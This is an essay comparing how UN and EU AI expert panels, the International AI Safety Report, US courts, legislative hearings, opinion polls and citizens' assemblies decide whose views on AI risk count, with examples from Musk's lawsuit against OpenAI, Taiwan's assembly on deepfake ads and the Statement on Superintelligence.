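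The European Commission asked for a panel of 60 members with a doctorate or equivalent experience, 80% of them from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. Each of the 27 EU countries, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel, if it has a suitable candidate and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. These limits don't depend on population, so Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, can have as many members as Germany. If each of the 30 countries gets its minimum of one member, that fills half the places.

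When two candidates are equally qualified, the European Commission prefers the one whose gender is underrepresented. Two people hardly ever have exactly equal qualifications, so the rule's effect depends on how similar their qualifications must be for the Commission to treat them as equal.

The European Commission chooses the panel's members, and the panel advises the Commission's own AI Office, so the Commission could choose people who are likely to agree with it. It has to use objective criteria and a public call, which makes this harder, but no outside body has to approve its choices, whereas the General Assembly has to approve the UN's.

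### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. Bengio and a team of over 30 wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and had full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback only. Another 24 senior advisers reviewed the draft, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The report's account mentions no open call and no quotas for region or gender. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

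Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft, as did civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the writers used the comments they thought appropriate. This arrangement lets companies correct mistakes about their own models without giving them a vote. But the acknowledgements list only the reviewers' names, so readers can't tell whether a company persuaded the writers to drop anything.

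Where experts disagree, the report's summary describes a range of possibilities, for example that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. The first edition, in 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of human control over AI implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. Describing the range is more honest than forcing a consensus, but it doesn't tell a minister whether the experts are evenly split or nine out of ten agree. Outsiders also can't follow Goldman's advice to check the dissenters' records and interests, because they don't know who the dissenters are. A disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or of anyone else who worked on it.

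| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people come forward | Open call; governments may also nominate | Open call | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel |
| Who decides | Secretary-General chooses, General Assembly appoints | European Commission | Writers control the text; the chair has final responsibility |
| Ties to AI companies | Members disclose them | Members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one | Companies review drafts |
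| Nationality | At most two members each | One to three members from each EU or EEA country | Over 30 countries and organizations have nominees |
| Gender | One of the criteria | Tie-break between equals | No stated rule |

The UN panel and the Safety Report also share some of the same people. Bengio leads both, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. If the panel and the report reach the same conclusion, a government should treat that as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

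### What a court will hear

These panels choose people and then let them write about anything within the panel's remit, whereas American federal judges rule on each opinion an expert wants to give. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court gave judges four questions to ask about scientific testimony. They can ask whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the method gives a wrong answer, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Judges have broad discretion and don't have to use all four.

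Suppose an expert wants to tell a jury that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2036. Nobody can test that figure before then, although parts of the reasoning are testable, such as whether today's models resist being switched off. Researchers have published surveys containing such figures, but a reviewer can check only how they ran the survey, not whether the answers are right. Nobody knows the error rate, and a good record on short-term forecasts doesn't supply one. AI researchers don't generally accept any one figure either. The 10% figure therefore does badly on all four questions. The more modest claim that AI carries serious risks would do much better.

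A judge came to a similar result, for different reasons, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk accused them of breaking a promise to run OpenAI as a charity, and his lawyers called Stuart Russell as an expert on AI safety. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyers accepted Russell's academic credentials but objected to testimony about extinction. One of them said Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years and had no scientific basis for doing so. That would come to about 10% to 26% over the decade.

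In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. She let him give the jury three of his four opinions: that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, that it presents substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI anyway. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody dealt with them adequately.

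Musk's side had confirmed that Russell cited other people's extinction probabilities without adopting them as his own. The judge held that an expert can't simply pass on what others have said, and that such unsupported figures could unfairly prejudice the jury. The first reason would also rule out followers who only repeat what Goldman's guru says. The ruling did less to stop experts from straying outside their field. Russell's opinion about companies' incentives is further from computer science than his opinion about catastrophe, but the judge accepted it because of his long experience and the evidence he cited of massive investment.

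She also excluded posts that a former OpenAI executive published on 17 May 2024 about why he was leaving. The date and description match Jan Leike's warning. Such posts are hearsay if a party uses them to prove that their claims are true, because the other side can't cross-examine a post. The invented former employee would have to come to court and answer questions.

Before Russell took the stand, the judge warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Musk had already been able to tell the jury that AI could kill everyone because he was explaining why he helped to found OpenAI, but Russell could not say this as a scientist. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay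 and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Russell, whose fee was $5,000 an hour, spoke about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis.

In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to consider a Stanford professor's declaration about the dangers of deepfakes, despite the professor's good credentials, because the declaration cited articles that an AI system had invented.

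### Hearings and summits

Legislators and summit hosts can invite anyone they like without explaining their choices. In autumn 2023 the Democratic leader of the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, held nine "AI Insight Forums" that were closed to the public and reporters. The guests at the first included Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and the AI researcher Deborah Raji. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to technology billionaires advising senators in private. Later forums had a wider range of guests, and over 150 people attended the series.

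The Bletchley summit that November was also by invitation. More than a hundred organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that the summit had marginalized the communities and workers whom AI would affect most. The government could reply that holding a small meeting about the most advanced AI had got both China and the United States to sign a declaration. Few trade unionists could have helped with the technical questions, but they might well have objected to the hosts' decision, made before anyone arrived, to concentrate on the most advanced AI.

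Britain's invitations to the 2023 Bletchley summit continued to influence official advice long after the summit ended. According to the UK government notice *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, the advisory panel for the report of that name consists of nominees from the 30 nations invited to Bletchley and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. Countries that Britain hadn't invited therefore had no nominee of their own.

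Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes two meetings, held within about six weeks of each other in summer 2026, that used opposite rules for whom to include. At Évian in France, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, invited executives of leading AI companies to join them. In Geneva, the UN convened all 193 of its member states, with the scientific panel's first report to inform them. The executives were probably at Évian because they can decide what their companies build next. Many people who weren't there also know a lot about AI and have a great deal to gain or lose from it, but a government that wants a promise about future models has to talk to the executives, whether or not their opinions are reliable.

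The House of Commons committee was as free as the G7 to choose whom to hear when it planned its October hearing, and it chose to hear the companies' critics first. But the committee's next chair could hear the companies first without breaking any rule.

### How a stake gets someone in

All three panels look for qualifications first, and in each case people who mostly aren't AI experts do much of the choosing. The Secretary-General, the Commission's officials and the ministers who nominate advisers have the same difficulty as Goldman's novice, and so does a judge. But in court the other side's lawyers look hard for weaknesses in an expert's evidence, and nobody has that job when a government nominates someone to an advisory panel.

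Official bodies take stake into account mainly through nationality. The UN wants members from countries at different levels of technological development, the EU tries to give each country at least one member, and the Safety Report takes nominees from governments. Members are supposed to know something about how AI affects people in their home countries, though a professor who left a poor country twenty years ago may know little about how it affects workers there now. The Safety Report also sends its drafts to civil society groups, some of which speak for people AI has harmed. None of the three has a place for someone whose only claim to be heard is that AI will affect them.

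Courts treat stake differently depending on a person's role. People who sue in federal court must have a stake, which means showing that they have suffered an injury or are about to. Witnesses may have one, but the other side can tell the jury about it, which is why the judge allowed OpenAI's lawyers to question Musk about his own AI company. Jurors must not have a personal stake in the result. The nine jurors who heard Russell came from the San Francisco Bay Area and didn't have to know anything about AI. The bus driver would have no chance of a place on any of the three panels, but he could have sat on a jury like that one and helped decide whom to believe.

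## What happens when the public is asked about AI risk?

Members of the public are far more likely to answer a poll about AI than to sit on a jury about it. They may also be invited to a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery hear from experts and then make recommendations. A poll records what people think now, while an assembly is meant to show what they would think after learning about the subject.

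### Where experts and the public disagree

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people in the United States whose work concerned AI. In its report, published in April 2025, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. But more than half of both groups wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half of both feared that government would regulate it too little.

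Pew drew its experts from people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and most were men. Of the male experts, 63% expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's. *Visions, values, voices*, a 2025 University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers worldwide, found similar optimism, with 54% saying AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

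Experts and the public can expect the same things and still want different policies. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that could feel pain or see the world from its own point of view. The forecasts of the two groups were not significantly different. When the question was about 2034, for example, the median researcher gave a 25% chance that such AI would exist by then and the median member of the public gave 30%. But the public was much more cautious:

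| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public who agreed | AI researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 66% | 41% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 46% |

The first three rows resemble the case of the two ministers who accepted the same estimate but tolerated different amounts of risk. The last row fits that case less well, because the public also thought such AI would be more dangerous, and how dangerous it would be is partly a factual question. The two groups agreed on who should settle the factual questions, giving the most weight to technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and specialists in AI ethics.

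*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 American adults with the 100 people *Time* magazine had named in 2023 as the most influential in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulating it. This comparison is weaker than the other two because the groups didn't answer the same questions. The public wrote down their fears and hopes, but the researchers took those of the influential people from interviews in which *Time* had asked them about their own work, so people who worked on regulation would naturally have talked about it.

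Moreira and colleagues also found that women and people of colour on *Time*'s list often held different views from women and people of colour in the public sample. Balancing the numbers of men and women on official panels, as the United Nations does, may therefore reveal little about what most women think.

### What a poll can show

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 77% of American adults wanted AI companies to stop or slow down. A week earlier, CBS News and the polling company YouGov had found 55%. The gap was 22 points, and chance alone would rarely produce one of more than about 4 points between polls with margins of error of 3.5 and 2.5 points. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of both and covers three other polls.

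Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS gave no reason for slowing down and no end date. Someone who wants companies to test their models and then carry on as fast as they like could pick "slow down" in the Quinnipiac poll and "keep the current pace" in the CBS poll.

All five polls found a majority on the same side, and most Republicans agreed in three of the four that gave figures by party. It is therefore safe to say that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. But none of the five questions mentioned the possible downsides of slowing down, such as later medicines or a Chinese lead, so the answers don't show how much people would give up. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another poll in which 63% favoured a pause on both AI development and the building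 of data centres. Some of them may have said yes only because they didn't want a data centre nearby. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) argues that polls in general give only broad indications of how the public might judge particular proposals.

People also answer questions they have hardly thought about. Dreksler's team gave some respondents a year and asked for a probability, and gave others a probability and asked for a year. The median member of the public gave a 60% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100 in the first version, and a 90% chance by 2075 in the second. The second version didn't allow "never" as an answer, which explains some of the difference. The AI researchers were inconsistent too, with 70% by 2100 in one version and 90% by 2100 in the other, so lack of knowledge about AI can't be the whole explanation.

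A poll can also be accurate for a whole country and wrong about a small group within it. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, cite British surveys of smoking among Bangladeshi women, one of which put the rate at 1% and another at 6%. In a sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 20 members, and each of them moves the group's result by 5 points. Of the 44 papers on public AI surveys that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 14 claimed to have representative samples, and 38 had not tested their questions on participants at the design stage. Such surveys could almost entirely miss the views of a group whose members AI has wrongly accused of fraud.

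### How a citizens' assembly works

Organizers differ in the details, but most assemblies follow roughly the same steps:

1. A sponsor, usually a government, sets a question and says what it will do with the answer.
2. The organizers send invitations to thousands of random addresses or phone numbers.
3. They hold a second lottery among the people who accept, so that the members match the population in age, sex, region and education.
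4. The members, who usually get some pay, spend several days or weekends hearing from experts and campaigners and questioning them.
5. They discuss the question in small groups, each with a facilitator who tries to stop anyone from dominating.
6. They draft recommendations and vote on them, often requiring much more than a bare majority.
7. The sponsor replies, ideally in public and with reasons.

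DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes assemblies, argues on its *AI governance* page that choosing decision-makers by lot lets people take turns, since not everyone can take part in every decision. It adds that deliberation may slow decisions just enough to take safety into account.

The second lottery corrects for age and education, but not for how much people care about the subject. Suppose that 10% of the population is very worried about AI, and that 6% of the worried accept an invitation compared with 2% of everyone else. The worried will then make up 25% of the volunteers. Organizers can correct for this too by asking volunteers about AI beforehand and choosing a group whose answers match a national poll. The organizers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly did this for concern about climate change.

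### Assemblies on AI

The best-known case is from Taiwan, where fraudsters in 2024 were using AI to make advertisements in which famous people seemed to recommend investments. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says that the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what should be done, then chose a group of 447 people that matched the population. They met online in groups of ten, and an idea went forward only if the member proposing it persuaded the other nine. An AI system combined the proposals from the 44 groups. According to Tang, 85% of the members agreed with the resulting package and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties backed legislation, and within a year advertisements that impersonated people had fallen by 94%.

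Governments rarely act this quickly on an assembly's recommendations. However, Tang ran the ministry responsible, and the fall doesn't show how much the assembly contributed. Legislators might have passed a similar law without it, because the fraud was already notorious. The subject also suited an assembly in two ways that extinction from AI does not. Nearly everyone loses from fake advertisements except the fraudsters and the platforms that sell the space, and members could judge the problem from their own phones.

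Other exercises have had less effect. Belgium, which held the presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, assembled 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends to write a citizens' view of AI for Europe. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, while they were still meeting, so they couldn't influence the most important European law on the subject. In Britain, a People's Panel of 11 followed the events around the 2023 Bletchley summit, which gave the public some presence there, but 11 people are too few to represent a country. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes Canadian assemblies on online expression that recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and transparency in decisions made by algorithms.

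In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, worked with OpenAI to have about 1,000 Americans rank the risks of AI. Participants repeatedly chose the more important of two statements about what making AI safe should involve, and they could add statements of their own. One of their main concerns was relying too heavily on a technology that people don't understand. The expert panel in the Delphi study ranked excessive reliance twentieth out of 24 for severity. The experts may have been right about severity, or the public may have noticed a slow harm that specialists in weapons and cyberattacks overlook. The participants chose alone and without a briefing, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to an assembly.

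The same nonprofit helped Anthropic collect principles for its chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on those principles gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies. She points out that the public had no part in the new principles Anthropic published in January 2026, which a small internal team wrote with advice from a few outsiders.

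It is harder to tell whether deliberation changes people's minds, and whether it changes them for the better. A final agreement of 85% doesn't show how many people changed their minds, since many may have agreed from the start. The most convincing evidence comes from organizers who question members before and after deliberation, and put the same questions to similar people who stayed at home. In 2019, Stanford researchers did this with about 500 American voters who spent a weekend discussing national policy, though not AI. Among Republican members, support for deporting all illegal immigrants fell from 79% to 40%. A one-sided briefing might produce as large a change as real learning, so organizers also need to test what members learned.

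### Who briefs the citizens?

Few members of an assembly arrive knowing how an AI company tests its models, so they depend on whoever explains it to them. The sponsor usually appoints a committee to choose these speakers, and the committee faces the same difficulty as the clerk with two hundred applications.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate shows how expert advice can cause resentment. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that some of its 150 members thought experts were steering the discussion, particularly when the experts' advice conflicted with what members wanted. That doesn't prove the experts did anything wrong. An engineer who tells members their favourite idea won't work is doing her job, even if it feels to them like steering.

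The choice of briefers would matter more for AI, because the experts disagree about what the main danger is. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety would not come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. It imagines a world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a problem for the distant future. People might then have cited that conclusion for years as the considered judgement of humanity.

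The post gives a good reason to include AI safety researchers among the briefers. But a specialist in discriminatory hiring software could make a similar case for her own subject, and whoever insists on a topic is helping to set the agenda. One remedy is to let rival camps each name some of the briefers and let members call others. The organizers could also test how much the choice matters by dividing members at random into two halves, each with a different set of briefers. The choice would be less of a worry if both halves made the same recommendation, but if they disagreed, the sponsor would know that the organizers had largely decided the result.

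A larger assembly would not solve this problem. Tang claims that assemblies of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to agree on the same things, so a small one saves time. That may be true, but assemblies that hear the same briefing could all make the same mistake. Condorcet's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people's errors are independent.

Some questions depend less on the briefing than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, when nobody will have time to consult anyone, and could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Members would need to know what the officials did, but they wouldn't have to decide whose forecast of AI's abilities to believe. Lippmann might have approved, since he thought the public could judge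 whether people in charge were following a settled rule.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal is for a global citizens' assembly. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower progress, Landemore and Tang's essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposed one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They had made a similar case for choosing citizens at random in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

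In their 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, and a hunter chases a hare only after losing faith in the others. Suppose that two companies each value a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 4, and slowing down alone at 0. A company should then slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 40%. It doesn't have to be forced if it has enough assurance, which according to the essay requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are invited by the companies and use the companies' own definitions of danger can't reassure a rival government.

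Assurance works only if the companies and governments prefer a shared slowdown. If racing ahead while the rival slows down were worth 12 instead of 4, a company would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. The essay argues that a temporary lead isn't worth the risk of ruining everyone. President Trump apparently disagrees. According to Hendrix, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" when he rejected a slowdown in September. A government with that view would need some penalty or reward to slow down.

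It is also unclear how well an assembly would serve as the witness. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre, so they would have to trust the evaluators' reports, as everyone else does. They could add a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, made by people who don't own shares in AI companies or command an army. But the US government might suspect that members from China were afraid to speak freely, and the Chinese government might distrust the organizers.

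In the August essay, Landemore proposed a faster process with three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would draft a set of principles within months. Then people would discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a global assembly convened by the United Nations would ratify the principles or replace them. The result would be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though she thinks it could gain similar weight over decades.

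Landemore acknowledges the weaknesses. Chatbot users aren't a fair sample of humanity. The models that would summarize their answers often express values more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. The first stage would also give the companies control of the exercise that is supposed to guide them. She accepts this because no government can reach so many people so quickly.

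Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several designs that are less centralized, including a network of local discussions that share a common format, and a body that would pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. Something of this kind may be necessary because an assembly of 10,000 would include about one person in 800,000, and Tang concedes that most people would never get an invitation.

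### Does taking part give people power?

Some political scientists think that supporters of assemblies misunderstand how democracy works. In their view, people mostly form their opinions as members of unions, churches, parties and campaigns, and they keep to the compromises those groups make because they will have to deal with one another again. An assembly takes individuals out of their groups, asks them to reason together as if they had no interests, and then disbands. If the government ignores them, nobody has enough supporters or money to punish it.

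France is their main example. President Macron set up the climate convention after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, and asked its 150 members how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels in a socially just way. After seven sessions, they made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to submit these "without a filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government, but Ter-Minassian writes that the 2021 law weakened several of the most important. The French news site Reporterre found in 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals unchanged. The members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

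Ireland is a better example for the other side. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and the next year 66% of voters approved a referendum that removed the constitutional ban. The assembly had no more power than the French one. But legalizing abortion required a referendum, and campaigners on both sides had organized for decades, so politicians couldn't quietly drop the issue. This suggests assemblies work best alongside the organized groups their critics value.

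Organized groups can also work without a lottery. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* describes how doctors, patients and donors' families argued over a formula for allocating kidneys to Americans who need transplants. Their interests conflicted, and some could live or die by the result, but after about ten years they agreed on a formula that most could accept. The critics present this as how democracy should work, and they may be right, but ten years is longer than many AI researchers expect to have.

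A related dispute is about the public's role in designing ordinary AI systems. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) that participation takes a lot of time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a strong justification. In his view, coercion would be one, which is why citizens should have a say over taxes. But he thought AI creates no new coercion, and that its pervasive effects come from the society around it.

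Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it in so deeply that nobody can opt out. In that sense electricity is coercive too, yet few people think that every customer should help to design the grid. Their reply is stronger where a particular system decides something important, such as whether a person gets a loan or goes to prison. Himmelreich's objection has little force when AI might kill everyone, since it is hard to imagine a more pervasive effect.

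The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Himmelreich supports public deliberation about how to govern AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that much of what is now called participation gives people no power, and they want participants to be able to refuse a system altogether, which developers seldom allow. They also want laws and outside audits to support participants, and research into forms of ownership that would give developers less control. By their standard, almost every exercise described above falls short, because the sponsor could ignore the result.

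### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban that would last until there was both a scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. This would give the public real power over whether to lift the ban, but the statement doesn't define either condition.

To measure a consensus, someone has to decide which scientists count. Suppose a survey covers 2,700 machine-learning researchers and 270 safety researchers, and consensus requires 90% agreement. If 95% of the first group and only 40% of the second say superintelligence would be safe, the combined figure is exactly 90%, which meets the threshold even though most of the people who study the danger disagree. Requiring 90% of each group would prevent this, but it would let 28 safety researchers block the decision.

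The survey would also have to define "safe", since every scientist might agree that the work was safe while privately giving extinction a 1% chance. It would be better to ask each scientist for a probability. The threshold would then be a level of risk, which scientists have no special authority to set. Good evidence about controlling superintelligence may also require building something close to it, which the ban would forbid. Researchers might get some of that evidence by testing less capable systems, if they could agree on how far the results apply to superintelligence.

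The September polls show how much measured public buy-in depends on the question. A poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the statement found that 64% of American adults thought either that superhuman AI should wait until scientists had proved it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. That figure combines two very different positions, because only people who hold the first might consent once the scientists agreed.

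An assembly could show what people think after hearing the evidence. But if 70% of its members approved and 60% of the public still objected, the objectors would have little reason to accept a decision based on a briefing they never heard. A referendum after the assembly, as in Ireland, would give them a vote and some of the same information. The vote would also have to be international, because the danger is. Just over a third of the world's people live in India and China, so they could block a two-thirds majority if they all voted no. Counting one vote per country would give Liechtenstein as much weight as India.

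One condition could easily be met without the other, and the ban would then stay. Few people would object if the public approved and the scientists didn't, perhaps because people badly wanted the medicines that superintelligence might discover, since a majority vote can't make a dangerous machine safe. The ban would be more contentious if the scientists approved and the public didn't, because patients might die waiting for a cure that nearly every expert thought was safe to pursue. Someone who sees public consent as a right would accept this, much as a doctor accepts a patient's refusal of a good treatment, but someone who sees consent mainly as a protection against danger would think the scientists had already removed the reason for the ban.

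The statement requires both, so it treats building superintelligence too early as a worse mistake than building it too late. That fits the signatories' belief that building it too early might be a permanent mistake. But the statement doesn't say who would judge when the world has met the conditions, and a government that wanted the technology badly enough could choose its own scientists and write its own poll.
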